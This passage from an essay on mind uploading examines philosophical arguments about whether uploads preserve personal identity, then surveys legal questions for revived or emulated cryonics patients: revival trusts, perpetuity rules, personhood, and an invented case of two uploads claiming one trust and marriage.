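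Wiley and Koene argue that scan-and-copy and instantaneous replacement differ only in distance. In scan-and-copy, technicians might build the new brain across the room, whereas in instantaneous replacement the devices are already in the patient's head. But a device cannot occupy the same space as the neuron it replaces. Their centres are some 10 to 100 microns apart, so the neuron's function still jumps from one place to another. Over about 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why anyone who accepts those jumps should object to one of a few metres across a room.

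The total distance is less impressive than it looks. If 50,000 people in a stadium each move half a metre, they move 25 kilometres in total, and the crowd is still in the stadium. The argument doesn't depend on the total, however. If 50 microns is safe and five metres is fatal, then either the patient dies at some exact distance, or over some range she is partly herself and partly somebody new, even though the resulting brain is the same in every case. Wiley and Koene find neither idea defensible. They also find it suspicious that people trust distances too small to notice and fear those they can see, and they wonder whether much smaller aliens would draw the line elsewhere. Distance does seem unlikely to decide survival, and their opponents can concede this without giving up much of their position.

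Instantaneous and gradual replacement differ in speed. Replacing 86 billion neurons would take 100 days at 10,000 a second and one day at a million a second. If only slow replacement is safe, there must again be either an exact speed at which the patient dies or a range of speeds over which the patient gradually becomes somebody else. No test could detect the change, so Wiley and Koene apply Occam's razor and drop the idea that speed matters.

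Small steps can add up, as when someone removes grains from a heap one at a time until it is no longer a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everybody already agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute here is over whether the two ends of the range differ at all. This is a fair defence, but it gives no independent reason to think that the ends are alike.

The authors say that if both comparisons hold, either scan-and-copy and gradual replacement both preserve the person or neither does. A reader could accept every step and decide that gradual replacement is fatal too. The authors have a separate reason for favouring the view that both preserve the person. We count two copies of a book as the same book, and they think a person is likewise a pattern that different objects can embody. Olson used *Moby-Dick* to attack a similar view, and his objection that people change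 while texts do not applies here as well.

### Weber's reply

A blogger responding to an early version of Wiley and Koene's paper in Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015) objected that resistance to copying rests on continuity, not physical separation. The philosopher Clas Weber has since worked out what kind of continuity that might be. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, he disputes their argument from speed but does not address their argument from distance. He starts with ordinary objects. A car whose parts are replaced over the years remains the same car, but if a garage discarded every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car. Speed seems to matter for cars, so Wiley and Koene need a special reason why it should not matter for people.

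Weber thinks the speed of replacement matters because it affects immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. He gives the example of an object with 100 parts, where a new part counts as old after three units of time. If someone replaces one part per unit, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, and old parts contribute 97% of what causes the object's next state. The figure falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all 100 are replaced at once. On this account, gradual replacement leaves one brain that slowly turns from tissue into silicon, while instantaneous replacement and scan-and-copy both destroy one brain and start another.

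If an artificial neuron must work for an hour before it counts as an old part of the brain, then 3.6 billion of the 86 billion neurons would be new at any moment in the one-day procedure, and old parts would still make up about 96% of the brain. Under the model, Weber could therefore accept even a replacement that took a single day.

Weber admits that he cannot say exactly how much immanent causation a person needs to survive. There may be a level above which a person fully survives, and below it a range of cases with no definite answer. He suggests that this is hard to accept about oneself because we imagine such cases from the inside, and nobody can imagine a borderline case of having an experience. But most things in nature have borderline cases, and he would be surprised if people were an exception. This seems a reasonable answer to the complaint about cut-offs and blends.

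Wiley and Koene could reply with a slightly altered version of instantaneous replacement, in which the devices share the neurons' work for a day before the switch turns the neurons off. The devices should then count as old parts under Weber's test, so the patient survives. In the original version, the devices only observe during that day, so she dies, even though the same devices end up in the same places doing the same things. Wiley and Koene could argue that her survival shouldn't depend on such a small difference.

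They could also reject his premise that a person needs one continuing piece of mental hardware. Max More rejected it in his dissertation, and anyone who accepts More's looser causal condition can agree with Weber about cars and still expect to survive a scan. Weber set out to show that someone can rationally prefer gradual replacement, and he succeeds, but he does not claim to have proved the premise. Wiley warns that gradual replacement may take centuries longer to develop than scan-and-copy, in which case people who wait for it will die first. That gives them a reason to hope that copies are survivors, but the possible delay is not evidence for this.

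### Two people at once

Wiley and Koene set aside the case that troubles many people most, in which the scan leaves the original brain unharmed and two people wake up. They point out that gradual replacement could also produce two people if the devices left the neurons alive, so the objection doesn't apply only to scan-and-copy. For such cases they recommend branching identity, the view that two or more later people can each be a true continuation of one person. Wiley and Michael Cerullo, who is affiliated with Carboncopies and the Brain Preservation Foundation, have each defended this view at length.

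A common argument for this view starts from the fact that patients can survive the loss of one hemisphere of the brain. Suppose surgeons could move each of a woman's hemispheres into a separate body. If only one transplant worked, she would survive in that body, and it would be odd if the success of the other killed her. Supporters of branching conclude that she continues in both bodies, and that a person whose brain survives a scan continues both as the original and as the upload.

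If the woman is numerically identical to each of two later people, they must be identical to each other, but two people leading separate lives are not. Parfit's solution was that she is strictly identical to neither but keeps what matters in survival. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* offers another solution, which distinguishes a type, such as a novel, from its tokens, the printed copies. Wiley (2023) takes the same approach in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*. On his view, a scan makes a second token of one person. The two become different people as soon as their experiences differ, and neither is more original than the other. He compares this to a cell dividing.

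Wiley's strongest argument is against the common reply, "But I would still be looking out of my own eyes." He says this is circular, because it uses "I" for the person in the old body from the start. After the scan, one person finds himself in the old body and thinks the procedure failed, while the other finds himself in the new body and thinks it worked. Neither experience shows which of them is the original person. But the two have equal claims only if nothing else favours the one with the old brain, and Wiley's opponents think that having the old brain does favour him. The type theory also faces Olson's objection that the woman will not be exactly the same type tomorrow as she is today, whether or not she is scanned. To say who continues her, Wiley needs a relation such as psychological continuity, and it's not clear what types then add to Parfit's account.

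Advocates also disagree about whether anyone may end a branch. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report that some proponents of emulation think every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one would be a death. They attribute a different view to Hayworth's 2010 essay, that identity consists mainly in memories, so people might sometimes be allowed to make and delete branches as long as the memories persist. In the essay, Hayworth says a self can exist as several copies at once, but he does not discuss deleting one.

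Hayworth's *Psychological Counseling for First-time Teletransport Users* (2017) is a mock leaflet from a firm that sends people to Mars by scanning them and building duplicates there. A court has ruled that the passenger on Earth must wake up and be able to talk to his duplicate by video. He then presses a button to choose which of them to release and which to destroy. The firm tells him not to worry, because the duplicate lacks only his memories of the hour or so since the scan. It compares this to sedatives that erase patients' memories of up to an hour spent awake before surgery, and argues that nobody thinks those patients have ceased to exist.

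These words come from a firm selling tickets, in a leaflet that also mentions breakdowns and hostage situations, so they are not a plain statement of Hayworth's view. The comparison is a good one for anyone who thinks that only memory matters, since an hour of experience is lost in both cases, but others will see an important difference because the sedated patient wakes up with the same brain that had the lost hour. The reassurance also applies only to short gaps, and even the firm admits that a gap of months or years would raise questions about identity. An upload who had lived apart from her original for a year would have a year of memories that nobody else had, and deleting her would destroy them.

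### Choosing a theory

A long article on the "copy problem" in Alcor's *Cryonics* (2019) starts from the claim that no future discovery will solve the problem. Several theories of survival fit every possible observation, so the writer proposes choosing the one with the best consequences. The writer says that people with a "restrictive" outlook, who think the original body may be necessary, should pay for the most complete preservation available. On the "expansive" outlook, which the writer favours, a person survives if no reasonable empirical test can show otherwise. If there are two copies, one person has split and nobody has died. The writer compares this to a man who watched football this afternoon but could have gone for a walk. Whichever he did, he would still have been a continuation of the man he was that morning.

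The writer even accepts a copy made without any information from the original, which More's causal condition would rule out. The writer also says that a copy who was somebody else would still have a right to exist, but that nobody has a duty to die so that such a person can take their place.

The claim that observation cannot settle whether a person survives as an upload seems right, since both sides expect the upload to behave the same way. But a theory's pleasant consequences are no reason to believe it, and a cautious patient who also judged theories by their consequences could reach the opposite answer. She could insist that technicians repair her own brain, because a destructive scan would end any chance of bringing her back if copies are not survivors. If they are, she loses little by insisting on repair, unless it never becomes possible.

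The Brain Preservation Foundation's *The Transporter Test and the Three Camps of Brain Preservation* sorts people into "Reanimators, Uploaders and Uncertains". McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis. They invited 46, mostly through their own networks and a conference's list of speakers, and 22 replied between April and June 2025. They asked respondents about whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done optimally, on brain-like hardware if necessary. Thirteen (59%) mostly or fully expected it would be revival and allow continuity of experience, and three (14%) leaned that way. One (5%) was unsure, one (5%) leaned against, and four (18%) mostly or fully expected it would not.

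That is 73% for and 23% against, but each respondent counts for more than four percentage points. The answers also combine "mostly" with "fully", and revival with continuity of experience, so respondents who expected one without the other had no good option. People who have made careers in biostasis are likely to be more hopeful than most. McKenzie and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, and a survey of philosophers in which 40.1% called teletransportation death and 35.2% called it survival.

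The practitioners gave emulation an average 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, compared with 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for conventional cell repair. The five who doubted that emulation is revival work in a field that, on average, considers it the method most likely to succeed. Asking the first uploads may not help them decide because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, and one of a sceptic would probably be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

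## Legal identity, property and relationships after revival, 1995 to 2026

The law treats all preserved cryonics patients as dead, whatever practitioners believe about emulation. Stephen Bridge explained the consequences in the first 1995 issue of Alcor's magazine *Cryonics*. He was not a lawyer, but he had spent nearly 18 years in cryonics, and he told readers that the patients were "Not alive, not in-between, but DEAD". When a doctor certifies a person's death, their property passes to their heirs and their marriage ends.

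The law has changed little since. Mohammed (2024), in *Rest in Freeze*, found no state or federal statute written for cryonics, and the procedure can still begin only after legal death. Sega (2006), an estate lawyer, cites the case of Thomas Donaldson, who wanted Alcor to preserve him before his inoperable brain tumour killed him. In 1992 a California appeal court held that he had no constitutional right to be preserved before death.

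Legal death also has advantages. Life insurers pay out, and a patient can leave her body to Alcor as an anatomical gift, which prevents her relatives from burying it, but a coroner can order an autopsy. Bridge expected years of chaos if cryonicists persuaded the authorities that their patients were alive, because insurers might refuse to pay without a death certificate and he doubted that anyone could donate a living body. Max More's proposed status for "deanimate" people would raise the same problem. According to Mohammed, about 90% of Alcor's members pay for preservation with life insurance. An upload who claimed in court that she had never died would be implying that her insurer had paid too early.

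### Revival trusts

A member cannot leave money to herself, because a dead person cannot own property. She can create a revival trust instead. On her death, a trustee takes legal ownership of the money and invests it for a beneficiary, who can go to court if the trustee misuses it. If somebody revives her, the trustee pays her. Levenberg (2011) describes two obstacles in *Reasoning from the Unborn to the Undead*.

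The rule against perpetuities stops people from controlling property long after their deaths. A beneficiary's interest must become definite no later than 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the trust began. If a trust begins in 2030 and the youngest person it names is a newborn who lives to 90, the deadline is 2141. Revival might come later than that, so the traditional rule would make the gift void from the start. Many states have repealed or relaxed the rule, partly to attract trust business. Florida allowed 360 years when Sega lectured in December 2005. By 2024, Florida allowed 1,000 years and Arizona 500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024).

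The other obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that nearly every trust needs an identifiable beneficiary, and a preserved patient is not a person in law. Levenberg's preferred solution is based on *Davis v. Davis*, a divorce case in which the Tennessee Supreme Court held that frozen embryos were neither persons nor property but deserved special respect because of their potential for human life. If courts gave preserved patients a similar status, a patient could be the trust's only beneficiary, but Levenberg thought judges were unlikely to agree. He thought they were more likely to treat the patient like a child not yet conceived, whose interests a court-appointed representative can protect. Such a child cannot be the only beneficiary, so the trust would also need another one.

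Practising lawyers disagree about whether the revived person is the same person. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks so, and often has the trust pay relatives or the cryonics organisation in the meantime. Mark House, an Arizona lawyer who works with Alcor, considers the revived person a different person in law, partly because he thinks nobody can be the beneficiary of their own trust. He makes the revived person the only beneficiary, which Levenberg thought the comparison with an unconceived child would rule out. A trust for a purpose, such as maintaining a frozen body, might avoid the difficulty. *A Cold Head Is Not Just for Beer Anymore* (Beyer, 2020) reports Thomas Simmons's conclusion that South Dakota and the Cayman Islands are the best places for such a trust.

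House's approach could suit uploads well, because a trustee could pay an upload who fitted the trust's description without deciding whether she was the same person as the dead woman. Even someone who thinks an upload is only a copy could accept this, since people often leave money to others.

### Alcor's terms and the meaning of revival

Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* describes a model trust for members who can contribute at least $500,000, the same minimum House required in 2024. Alcor's *Multi-Investor Future Income Trust* describes a pooled version with a minimum of $25,000 and a separate fee of $5,000. After a member dies, her trust receives cash and buys shares in a company that pools the members' money and invests it. After revival, the trustee cashes in the shares and manages the money for her. These terms come from archived pages and may have changed.

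The company's expenses cannot exceed 1.5%, presumably of the fund's assets each year. If the company charged the full amount for a century, the fund would be worth about 78% less than it would have been without the charges. The pooled trust also holds no property, so a member who put her house into the plan would have money instead of the house when she was revived. Sega suggests a separate trust to maintain a home until its owner can live there again.

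It is unclear whether an emulation would count as the member revived. Alcor's *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* defines cryonics by the hope of "future revival of a person", but neither defines revival nor mentions emulation. It does not promise to revive anyone, and it states that the membership agreement is not a trust. Alcor's public descriptions of the two revival trusts do not define revival either, though members can ask for the full text of the model trust. A member who wants an upload to receive her money should have her lawyer write that into her own trust.

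Hoyt requires her clients to say what they would count as revival. Some insist on being the same person with all their memories, some would accept a clone, and others don't mind having no body if their brain is uploaded. House appoints a trust protector, a person or organisation with the power to amend the trust and decide whether revival has happened.

Greenleaf Trust describes revival trusts as being held until revival "through cryonics or mind files". A mind file is a set of records of a person's memories and personality, which software might one day use to imitate them. A program built only from such records would be a simulation, not an emulation. If a carelessly worded trust paid out to the program, there might be no money left for the person if technicians later revived them from their brain.

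### Who the revived person would be

Sega would base a revived patient's rights on how much of her psychology had survived. If her psychology is fully continuous, she is the same person. If her personality has changed significantly, she is more like an heir or descendant of the woman who died, and if it has changed completely, she is a new person to whom different law applies. Sega was discussing patients revived from cryopreservation, but a court could apply his test to uploads because it concerns only psychology.

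In his conclusion, Sega predicts that the law will probably treat revived people as heirs as long as preservation has to follow death. This does not fit well with his three grades. A patient who woke with all her memories would be the same person by his test, but the law would probably still treat her as an heir because she had a death certificate.

In *The Future of Death*, Hughes proposes a threshold for legal identity. A revived patient who has kept enough of her memory and personality keeps her legal identity, while one who falls below the threshold is a new person, perhaps a successor or relative of the old one. Hughes does not say how much is enough. He advises cryonicists to leave instructions on whether they want to be revived if they would probably come back as somebody else. He devised the threshold for patients who had lost information, but he also argues that rights should depend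 on consciousness regardless of what supports it, so an emulation with enough continuity should qualify. Under any such threshold, small differences in recovered memory would have serious legal consequences, and lawyers would fight over them.

Even if a court recognized an upload as the former owner of a house, she might not get it back. Sega compares preserved patients to missing people who return after a court has presumed them dead. Some of those people can recover their property or its value from heirs or buyers, but the right may expire, after five years in his example. He asks what a returning owner should receive if her empty plot now has a hotel on it. Hughes writes that most states protect heirs from liability for property distributed in error. Sega doubts that the comparison is exact, since everyone knows where a frozen patient is. The comparison still suggests that an upload who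 woke after fifty years would lose a property claim against her heirs, and that she would do better to claim as the beneficiary of a trust.

In a December 2007 lecture, Max More warned that people who were uploaded, reconstructed from records or revived from suspension might find that a society with a conservative definition of personhood had taken away their rights and assets (More, 2008). He wanted legal status to depend on having enough of the elements of personhood, such as desires, dispositions and psychological traits, and not on memory alone.

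To justify those rights, More used contractarianism, the theory that fair rules are those people would agree to if nobody could dominate or threaten anybody else. The parties would weigh the benefits and harms to the upload and to everyone around her. This seems a good way to settle how much property an upload should get back, since her heirs would have a say. It is less useful for deciding whether she is a person. More says everybody can be a contracting agent, but a sceptic who considers the upload a machine will not accept her as one of the parties.

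Biostasis' *Bootstrap Personhood*, a column from *Cryonics* in August 2013, proposes a way for an upload to control property without legal personhood. Even if trustees were willing to pay an upload, she could not own the money unless the law recognised her as a person. Corporations are already legal persons, so a member would set up a company during her life, perhaps with her own name, and give its shares to a non-profit organisation run by cryonicists. The company would be the beneficiary of her trust while she was frozen. If she woke as an upload without legal personhood, the organisation's unalterable by-laws would require it to run the company on her instructions. The company could own her keepsakes, sign contracts and sue. If the law later recognised her, she would receive the shares.

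The columnist admits that the plan may be "a semantic improvement more than a functional one", and worries that public hostility to corporate rights could undermine it. A bigger weakness is that the upload could not sue the organisation if it ignored her. The columnist relies on the members' self-interest, because they would later need the same arrangement. That might work while the members expected to be frozen, but their successors a century later might have no such plans.

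### Spouses, children and friends

These writers pay less attention to relationships and mostly raise questions about them. Sega lists marital status and family relationships among a revived person's personal rights. He thinks the revived person keeps her obligations to her descendants, and that what she owes a new spouse's children depends on whether she is legally the same person, an heir or somebody new. Hughes compares the patient to a soldier who comes home after his wife has remarried and his estate has been settled, but he does not suggest that the second marriage should end.

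Fred and Linda Chamberlain, who founded Alcor, were more concerned about waking up alone. They wanted to be revived only if both could be revived at the same time (Chamberlain and Chamberlain, 2011). A couple can put this in writing, but the Chamberlains feared that nobody would carry it out. They proposed entrusting the decision to "cybertwins", conscious software versions of themselves built from recorded memories and attitudes, and wrote that nobody would have a stronger motive to respect their wishes. But they also suggested making the cybertwin both trustee and beneficiary, which would give it a financial motive to leave the original cryopreserved.

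Friends and relatives matter legally mainly as witnesses to a revived person's identity. In Asset Preservation Group's *Options for Safe, Secure and Legal Asset Preservation for Post-Resuscitation Access*, a list of hazards compiled by cryonicists, one contributor suggests that recognition by people who knew the patient could help show that she is "really you". Most of those people may be dead or frozen by the time she is revived. Another entry asks whether revived people will turn up at their great-grandchildren's homes "looking for handouts", and a court ruling on identity could not make the family welcome them.

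### Two uploads, one trust and one marriage

The following case is invented. A woman dies in 2030, leaving $500,000 in a trust that will pay her if she is revived, including by uploading. Her husband never remarries. In 2070, technicians scan her brain and mistakenly start two emulations from the same data. Both remember the wedding and signing the trust, and each claims the money and says she is still married to the husband.

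Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, argues in *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012) that several revived versions of a person should normally share one legal identity. A version that wanted a separate identity could go to court with psychological evidence that it had become a new person, or use something like no-fault divorce. The other entries in the table are inferences from rules written with one revived person in mind.

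| Rule | Who gets the trust? | Who is married to the husband? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads are not legal persons | Neither can own the money | Neither; the marriage ended in 2030 |
| House's trust | Whichever upload, or both, the trust protector accepts | Neither |
| Sega, same person | Both qualify, with no rule for choosing | Both have a claim, with no rule for choosing |
| Sega, heir | They share it as heirs | Neither |
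| Hughes, above the threshold | Both qualify, with no rule for choosing | Both have a claim, with no rule for choosing |
| Patient corporation | The company, which then receives two sets of instructions | Neither; a company cannot marry |
| Rothblatt | Both, as one legal person | Both, as one legal person, unless one separates |

Tests of psychological continuity fail here because both uploads pass them. Rothblatt defends a shared identity by pointing out that one person can be "of two minds" and still be one person. But someone of two minds can't be in two places at once, while these uploads could sell the same house to different buyers on the same afternoon. If they were one legal person, both contracts might bind them. Sharing an identity would work as long as they agreed. Rothblatt does not explain how they would divide the money after a separation.

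The woman could have avoided the dispute over money by stating in the trust either that the first upload to wake receives everything or that all uploads share equally. A court could follow either instruction without deciding which upload, if any, is her. Supporters of branching identity would presumably prefer equal shares, since they think both uploads continue her.

The marriage is harder to settle because the husband's wishes matter too. The existing rule that death ends a marriage probably gives the best result, since under it he owes neither upload anything and could marry one of them if the law allowed it and he and that upload both wanted to. Rothblatt also suggests that courts might cancel a revived person's death certificate retroactively. Taken literally, that would mean the marriage had never ended, and if the husband had married somebody else in 2040, he would have been a bigamist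 for thirty years.

### The case against inheritance by uploads

Heirs have a reasonable complaint about revival trusts, even when nobody asks them to return anything. A trust of $500,000 that grew by 3% a year after inflation and costs would be worth about $185 million in today's money after two centuries. The rule against perpetuities existed partly to prevent such accumulation. Levenberg replies that banks would invest the money, so it would not lie idle like a pharaoh's gold, and that revival trusts could stop wealth from building up in one family over generations. The first point is correct, but the fund would still serve the plans of someone who had been dead for two hundred years. As for the second, the wealth would still build up, but for a frozen individual instead of a family.

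If revival proves impossible, somebody has to decide when to stop waiting. Greenleaf Trust (2024) points out that a trust ending after a thousand years could leave thousands of distant heirs with tiny shares. Families also fight much sooner. Mohammed recounts that when the baseball player Ted Williams died in 2002, his children disagreed over whether he had wanted cremation or preservation, and a small handwritten note helped settle the dispute. Romanis and Mullock (2023) argue in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* that the law of England and Wales is poorly equipped to protect either the dead or their next of kin.

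An upload who claims assets because she is the same woman would find it hard to refuse the debts, since creditors could use the same argument. Sega thinks a revived person keeps her obligations, including taxes, and asks whether she should repay her life insurer, perhaps with decades of growth added. If the upload is legally a different person, as House would have it, she can take what the trust gives her without taking on the debts.

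Proving identity would also be difficult. Asset Preservation Group suggests recognition by friends, tests for certain memories, or a panel of experts. A program trained on a woman's diaries might pass a memory test, and a fund worth millions would be a strong incentive to build such a program. Records that trace her from the storage tank to the scanner to the running emulation would be better evidence. They would also fit More's requirement that the earlier person help cause the later one. They could expose an impostor, but they would not help to choose between two uploads from one scan.

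All these claims assume that an upload can be a legal person, and many people may reject this. JURIST (2021) examines the problem through the television series *Upload*, in which the dead characters gave up legal personhood by accepting a company's terms of service. California courts can refuse to enforce such contracts if they are harsh or one-sided enough, but the courts in the series would not recognise the mistreatment of uploads as harshness, because uploads are not legal persons. A cryonicist who signs an agreement with an emulation company could face the same problem.

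Tirkey (2026) proposes keeping human legal personhood separate from AI systems while accepting that computational representations of a person may have continuing legal significance. That might protect a dead woman's instructions about her scan, but it would not clearly let the upload own anything. Idaho and Utah have gone further and barred legal personhood for artificial intelligence. A court might or might not apply such a ban to an emulation, which is software but reproduces a particular person's brain. If the ban did apply, a patient corporation might be the only way for the upload to control property, unless legislators barred that too.
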